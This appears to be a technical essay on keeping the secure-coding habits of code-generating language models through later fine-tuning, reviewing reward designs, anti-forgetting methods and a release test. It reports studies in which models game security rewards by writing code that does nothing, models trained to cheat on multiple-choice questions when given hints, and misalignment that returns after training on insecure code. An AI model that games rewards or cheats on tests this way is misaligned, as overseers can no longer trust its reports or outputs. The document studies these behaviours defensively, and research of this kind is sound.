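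*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* includes an example in which a small change could count as a major security fix. Before training, the 7B model wrote a C function that reserved enough memory for a string and an extra slash, then copied the string with `strcpy`, which is notorious for not checking the size of its destination. The researchers concede that an overflow would require the string to grow between the two steps. After training, the model measured the string once and copied it with `strncpy`, which takes a limit. This is a reasonable precaution, but both versions are safe if the string stays the same, and a detector that searches for `strcpy` would still record the removal of a serious flaw.

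A program can also become secure by doing less, like the comment function that always returns an empty string. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, programs written with retrieved security advice passed the security check but rejected valid lists of languages such as "en-US, en; q=0.9". The advice was in the prompt and the model had no extra training, but a reward for security alone would reinforce the same kind of program.

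Exploit tests are harder to pass by changing only the style of the code. *Peer Pressure* (2026) trains attacking and defending models against each other, and bases every condition in the attacker's reward on running the code. It uses a static analyser only to classify and locate flaws for reporting. But exploit tests are hard to obtain. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, notes that reliable signals from execution are often weak or unavailable for detecting and repairing vulnerabilities.

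Any checker also leaves some weaknesses out of the reward. The vulnerable code behind PurpCode's prompts covers 90 of the more than 900 CWEs in the catalogue, and one of the most common is failing to close a file, which is seldom as serious as an injection flaw. SecCoderX may reward a program that avoids the intended weakness but contains another. Training will favour a shortcut that helps a program pass its tests but introduces an unchecked flaw, just as it would under a test-only reward.

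Some security gains extend beyond the code that the reward checks. PurpCode's security reward applied only to Python, yet the 32B model's share of secure Java programs on CyberSecEval rose from 53 to 83 per cent during reinforcement learning. In C it rose less, from 58 to 66 per cent. Many Java flaws, such as building a database query from user input, have close equivalents in Python, but C programs must also manage memory by hand.

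### How much security should count

*SecureCodeRL* gives function a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, but its reward could still favour a useless program over a working one. The function term, R_func, awards partial credit to help a weak model make progress: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for a program that runs without an error, 0.6 for one that also prints something, and up to 1 for passing the tests. A program with no security flaws that runs but prints nothing therefore scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64, while one that passes every test but has flaws serious enough to lose the whole security term scores 0.60.

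Lowering the security weight to 0.1 and raising the test weight to 0.9 would reverse the order, giving the silent program 0.46 and the vulnerable one 0.90. It would also make the security term easier to outweigh when a safeguard makes a program more likely to fail a test. The right weight depends on how the pass rates of secure and vulnerable programs differ, which varies between tasks and during training.

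A developer could instead reward only programs that pass both the functional and the security tests. This removes the trade-off, but a weak model will rarely earn a reward. If it writes a working, secure program in 4 per cent of attempts, eight attempts at a task will include at least one such program only about 28 per cent of the time. When all eight attempts fail, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Peer Pressure* also gives a reward only when all its conditions hold, and reports that an older reward with hand-chosen weights did no better.

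PurpCode scores security and function on different prompts, so the developer doesn't have to weight one against the other when scoring a single program. The balance depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer includes. However, the security reward does not check whether a program works, so a model could learn to write secure but broken code on the requests where security matters most. PurpCode's almost unchanged results on ordinary coding problems (83.5 per cent on HumanEval+ both before and after training for the 32B model) wouldn't reveal this.

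### No later stage, so far

None of the three projects trained its finished model further without a security reward and then tested it again. The best version in the *SecureCodeRL* pilot continued from an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint, but it kept the security term in its reward, and both checkpoints had perfect security scores. The developers of PurpCode and SecCoderX have released their models, so other researchers could train them further on tests alone or on ordinary instructions and measure how much of the secure-coding behavior remains.

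For PurpCode, such a test should include prompts without the system message that prohibits vulnerable code. Its security training included a message like this throughout, and the model's secure coding may partly depend on it. If so, later training on prompts without the message might leave the secure coding largely intact, much as chat data left the Python-triggered misalignment in place, but developers would benefit only if they included the message in their own prompts.

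## Ways to keep secure coding through later training

Developers can try several ways to preserve secure coding when they train a security-aligned model further on ordinary data. Most published tests of these methods measured refusals, and those that measured secure coding generally ended before any later training began.

### Mixing security examples into the new data

The simplest protection is to include some security examples in every later dataset. Take again the log-odds g that the model escapes a comment, and suppose that the average unrelated example lowers g by 0.001. A security example raises g, and it does so more strongly when the habit is weak, because the SFT gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of escaping. If a security example raises g by 0.1 × (1 − p) and such examples make up a share m of the data, the two effects balance when

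1 − p = 0.01 · (1 − m)/m.

With 10 per cent security examples, the model ends up escaping about 91 per cent of comments. With 5 per cent it escapes 81 per cent, and with 2 per cent only 51. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how mixing can stop a decline instead of just slowing it, and why a very small share may not be enough.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied which examples best preserve a model's refusals, rather than secure coding. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. In a preliminary test, they added 50 examples of one kind at a time, and refusals of harmful requests helped most. Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, selects examples by whether the answer refuses or complies, as well as by topic. In one version, a language model sorted the examples by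 type of harm and the researchers drew refusals evenly from each type. In another, they picked the refusals most similar to known examples of each type.

The table gives average harm scores on 700 harmful prompts, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). Without any safety examples, the score was 2.37.

| Examples added | Random choice | Refusals, even across harm types | Refusals, by similarity |
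|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.44 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

According to the abstract, 0.05 per cent extra data reduces harm by up to 41 per cent. That matches the fall in score from 2.37 to 1.39, but that fall took 100 examples, which is 0.5 per cent of 20,000. The 1.39 also comes from a single run, and the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples. Sampling evenly, which the researchers repeated several times, cut the score by 33 per cent with 100 examples, compared with 22 per cent for random choice. The number of examples mattered more than how they were chosen, since 250 random examples worked better than every selection of 150. But Pham and colleagues found that too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests.

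For secure coding, the counterpart of a refusal would be a working, secure answer to a request that tends to produce insecure code. The examples would probably need to cover many CWEs, since SafeCoder's gains mostly stayed within the CWEs in its training data. In the closest experiment on code, Mou and colleagues made a model's completions safer by mixing security-checked code into CodeAlpaca, but that model had no earlier security gain to preserve. Customers who fine-tune a released model can use this method only if they have suitable examples, which developers rarely publish with the weights.

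### Limiting how far the model moves

A KL penalty on the current stage's prompts does little to directly protect behaviour on other prompts. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem with SafeHold, a defence for companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. The company prepares eight fixed safety prompts with trusted refusals and adds two terms to the loss at every update. One term keeps the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer close to those of the frozen original. The other trains the model on the complete refusal, because a model can begin to refuse and then comply.

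When the customers' data was harmful, SafeHold lowered compliance with harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. The defended models scored about 10 points higher on HumanEval than the undefended ones and wrongly refused only 2.7 per cent of harmless requests.

These results are for refusals, and protecting the first token would do little for secure coding. A developer could instead apply the penalty to ordinary requests for web and database code, at the tokens where a secure program differs from the vulnerable version, with the security-aligned checkpoint as the reference. No published study appears to have tested this.

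Another option is to limit the weights themselves. Latif and colleagues use a rule called anchored weight decay:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α d_t − α λ (θ_t − θ_base).

Here θ_t is the weights after t steps, d_t is the direction in which training would otherwise move them, α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the anchor. The last term pulls the weights back towards θ_base, more strongly the further away they are. If d_t stayed constant at d, the weights would settle at a distance of d/λ from θ_base, so doubling λ would halve the distance. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead.

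Using this rule to protect secure coding would mean setting θ_base to the security-aligned checkpoint. The rule needs no security examples, but it limits learning of the new task and treats all weights alike. Keeping the weights close to the checkpoint doesn't guarantee protection either, since most of the safety loss in the Dolly run occurred over a small part of the total distance the weights moved.

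A more selective limit would protect only the weights that matter for security. In *GoodVibe*, Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such weights and tested the result on secure code. They showed each model secure and insecure programs and asked it to tell them apart. In every layer, they selected the 50 neurons (rows of a weight matrix) whose weights had the largest gradients on this task. They trained only these neurons on secure programs, making groups of similar neurons share their updates, and froze everything else. This trained about 1.9 million parameters per model, compared with 6.2 million for LoRA.

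On average across six models, a small judge model rated 32.8 per cent of the C++ programs secure before training and 87.6 per cent after. In Java the share rose from 57.2 to 77.6 per cent. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the gain was 29 percentage points instead of 55 in C++, and 5 instead of 20 in Java. The judges read the programs but did not run them, so some of the code rated secure may not have worked. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by about 1 per cent on average, although two Qwen3 models lost more on LiveCodeBench.

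Thang and colleagues conclude that security reasoning sits in a small set of neurons. I doubt it is so concentrated, because training randomly chosen neurons in their control experiment still produced more than half of the C++ gain. If security can be learned in almost any set of neurons, it can probably also be lost through changes to many different sets.

Freezing here protects the model's other skills from the security training, but it doesn't protect secure coding from later training. After the security training, Thang and colleagues fold the updates into the ordinary weight matrices, so whoever trains the model next can change every weight. SafeCoder's masks and the KL term in SVEN-style training don't constrain later training either, because a saved checkpoint contains the weights but not the rules used to train them.

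The later trainer therefore has to impose the limit. Freezing the same neurons again might not be enough, because changes elsewhere would alter the inputs they receive. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) address the loss of refusals in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They note that freezing scattered safety neurons had failed to prevent this loss in earlier work, and they freeze a band of adjacent layers instead. To find the band, they compared the model's internal activations within two kinds of pairs: two normal requests, and one normal request with one malicious request. The results for the two kinds were nearly identical in the early layers and diverged in the middle layers. Three pretrained models without safety training showed no such divergence.

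They then adjusted the edges of the band of layers by scaling its weights and counting how many requests the model refused. When they multiplied the weights of layers 7 to 12 in Llama 3 8B by 1.2, the number of malicious requests the model was inclined to answer fell from 29 to 9. Freezing the band during fine-tuning preserved most of the refusals, while freezing other layers did not.

The search relies on a difference between two kinds of request. But the same request can lead to either a secure or a vulnerable program, so a similar search for secure coding would have to compare activations while the model is writing a program, just before it adds or omits a safeguard.

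A company can impose such limits on its own later training stages or on customers who use its fine-tuning service, because it runs the optimiser in both cases, but it can't impose them on people who download the weights.

### Keeping security in a separate part

Security training can also leave the model's weights unchanged and store what it learns in an added component, such as a learned prefix or an adapter. A learned prefix is a set of vectors that the model processes before the user's request, like an instruction that can't be written in words. An adapter is a set of added weights, as in LoRA. Developers can save either component as a separate file and reattach it after later training has changed the base model.

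Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, compared seven kinds of component on eight code models with 1 to 16 billion parameters. They used about 140,000 Python files that had passed three static analysers as training data. They then tested the models on 81 prompts at six sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's choices are, and counted the programs that both compiled and passed security analysis.

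Prompt-tuning, which places learned vectors only at the model's input, did best on seven of the eight models. Prefix-tuning, which adds vectors at every layer, was usually almost as good. On the largest model, prompt-tuning raised the share of programs that compiled and were secure from 67.3 to 80.9 per cent, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 72.4 for SVEN. The two best methods cut injection flaws by about 92 per cent but hardly reduced path traversal or hard-coded passwords, where the right code depends more on the rest of the application.

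These gains should be discounted somewhat, because compiling is a weak test of whether a program works and the paper's figures don't quite agree. For the largest model, the results at the six temperatures average 62.3 per cent before prompt-tuning and 71.4 per cent after it, a gain of 9 points rather than the reported 14. The benefit also depended on temperature. At zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, prompt-tuning made six of the eight models worse and improved only the largest.

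Lee and colleagues kept the base weights frozen throughout, so they did not test whether a component still works once those weights have changed. There is reason to doubt it. A LoRA adapter adds BAx to a layer's output Wx, where x is the layer's input and A and B are the adapter's matrices. Later training replaces W with W′ and, by changing earlier layers, x with x′. The layer then computes

W′x′ + BAx′.

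The adapter's matrices are unchanged, but they now process inputs that differ from those in training, and their contribution may no longer be enough to make the model produce the safeguard. A prefix has the same weakness, because its effect depends on how the base model's attention responds to it. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* found that minor changes to prompts made code less secure under SVEN's secure prefix and more secure under its deliberately vulnerable one, and concluded that the prefix is entangled with the base model rather than independent of it. If small changes in wording can disrupt the prefix's effect, changes to the base model's weights may disrupt it too.

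The component may not fit an entirely new base model. *Heirloom* (2026), a study of personal adapters on phones, describes an upgrade in which the old adapter cannot be attached because the new model has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in three out of four of them, and a different vocabulary. If the architecture stays the same, a developer can reuse the adapter directly, but *ReLoRA* (2026) warns that this may miss interactions between the adapter and the changes in the base. Retraining the adapter restores performance but takes more compute than reusing it. Neither study concerns secure coding.

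A separate component is still convenient because a developer can remove it, test the model with and without it, and retrain it without changing the rest of the model. But the security data and training recipe will probably stay useful for longer, since the developer can use them to train a new component whenever the base model changes.

### Repairing the model afterwards

A developer can also accept that later training will do some damage and repair it at the end. For secure coding, a natural way to do this would be to repeat ProSec as a final stage. The best-documented repair after reasoning training involves refusals, not secure coding. Latif and colleagues worked on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B that gives harmful answers more often than Qwen does.

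Their method, ESPG, uses evolution strategies instead of gradients. At each step it makes 30 copies of the model with random noise added to the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model's weights towards the noise that scored well. Anchored weight decay pulls the weights back towards the released VibeThinker model to protect its mathematical ability. The whole training set is 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.8 scores the answers, rewarding refusals of the harmful requests and helpful answers to the others. During training, a system prompt tells the model to behave safely, which produces more good answers to learn from. The researchers remove that prompt for testing.

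The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to 200 harmful prompts, with eight attempts at each, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.5 | – |
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4 | 93.0 |
| with ESPG | 9.9 | 92.5 |
| with evolution strategies, no anchor | 13.8 | 91.5 |
| with GRPO | 15.2 | 88.0 |

ESPG brought the rate of unsafe responses back to about Qwen's level, but solved one fewer mathematics problem. The anchor made a clear difference, because an otherwise identical version without it improved by an amount that could be due to chance. The comparison with GRPO is less informative, because the GRPO run used 1,000 prompts and a different number of attempts.

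Latif and colleagues trained one model with one random seed for each method. The same Opus model provided the training reward and the main test scores, so the tuned model may have learned what Opus in particular accepts. They had also checked earlier exploratory runs on the 200 test prompts, which may have influenced their choice of settings. They say they still need to test properly whether the repaired model refuses harmless requests.

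Evolution strategies need only a score for each answer, so exploit tests could replace Opus to score answers when repairing secure coding. Thirty coding requests would probably not be enough, because each CWE requires its own safeguard, whereas a refusal looks much the same for every harmful request.

### Training for durability

If a developer can't control later training, the remaining option is to train the secure-coding habit in a way that makes it harder to undo. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on harmful chat answers in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5 per cent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, suppressed the misaligned behaviour in several ways, and then trained the model further.

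The researchers' own method, PEARL, is a form of GRPO that starts some attempts in the middle of a bad answer. They collect misaligned answers, cut them off at random points and have the model continue. A language-model judge scores each continuation, and only the newly written tokens affect the weights. This gives the model practice in recovering from a bad start, which it would rarely get from its own answers once most of them are good.

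The later training used either up to 18,000 additional examples of insecure code or 6,000 ordinary reasoning traces. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training on the additional insecure code.

| Suppression method | Before | After 18,000 insecure examples |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| GRPO | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | 1.0 | under 2 |

PEARL kept nearly all of its effect, GRPO lost some and SFT lost the most. The 6,000 reasoning traces hardly changed the rate after any of the methods.

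The researchers also trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint, then suppressed the behaviour. Even training on unrelated reasoning data brought some of it back. In GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating rate rose from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent when SFT had been used to suppress it, from 6.6 to 12.4 with GRPO and from 2.0 to 4.1 with PEARL. Training on 2,000 new examples of cheating raised the rate to 21.8 per cent with PEARL and roughly 36 per cent with the other two. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, SFT held up better than PEARL against the same 2,000 examples.

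This is close to the experiment that secure coding needs, because security alignment also suppresses an unwanted default behavior that later data can bring back. But He, Jiang and colleagues judged answers to eight open-ended questions, not code. A model just trained on 18,000 insecure programs could give harmless answers in chat and still write vulnerable code.

The same method could be applied to secure coding. A developer could cut vulnerable programs off partway and reward the model for finishing them safely, for example by validating input that the program has read but not checked. This would also train the model to recover from a bad early choice, such as an unsafe database library. It would take more compute than ordinary GRPO, since each coding request needs additional attempts from several starting points.

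### A check after every stage

Whatever protection developers choose, they can find out whether it worked only by testing the security of the model's code. Wu and colleagues' experiment with online comments suggests that the coding benchmarks developers already run can't replace this test.

The test can use tasks that test code with exploits, such as those in CWEval, with plain prompts that no training stage has used. Average scores can hide a loss of security, so it is better to look at tasks that the security-aligned model already handled well. For example, in the smallest model that Yao and colleagues trained on SecCodePLT+ with tests alone, the joint score rose along with the vulnerable-code rate because the model solved many more tasks.

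To find these tasks, the developer runs the security-aligned checkpoint 20 times on each candidate task and keeps those where at least half of the programs both work and resist the exploits. Both this checkpoint and the new one then make 20 fresh attempts at each task kept, and the result is the average fall, across tasks, in the share of programs that work and are secure. Reusing the first attempts would overstate the fall, because some tasks will have qualified through luck and the older checkpoint would score lower on them if it ran again. Requiring programs to work also catches a model that has become "secure" by writing code that does nothing.

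Each later checkpoint should be compared with the security-aligned checkpoint, not just with the previous stage. Otherwise a model could lose 4 points at each of five stages, pass every check and end up 20 points lower. Establishing what caused a drop would require a four-arm test, but the decision to release doesn't depend on the cause.

The developer also has to set the largest acceptable fall in advance, say 5 points, and block the release unless the test can rule out a larger one. Suppose 80 tasks qualify and the change varies between them with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is then 20/√80, or about 2.2 points, and the upper 95 per cent limit is 3.7 points above the measured fall. A model with a measured fall of 1 point would pass, but one with a fall of 2 points would not. With only 20 tasks, the upper limit would be more than 7 points above the measured fall,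 so even a model that showed no change would fail, and the developer should write more tasks rather than relax the rule.

A sharp drop in secure, working programs for a single type of weakness should also block the release, even if the average passes. If 4 of the 80 tasks involve database queries and the model's success rate on them falls from 90 per cent to 10, the average falls by only 4 points. The developer should have the model attempt those tasks again to confirm the drop, then retrain it and repeat the whole check before release.
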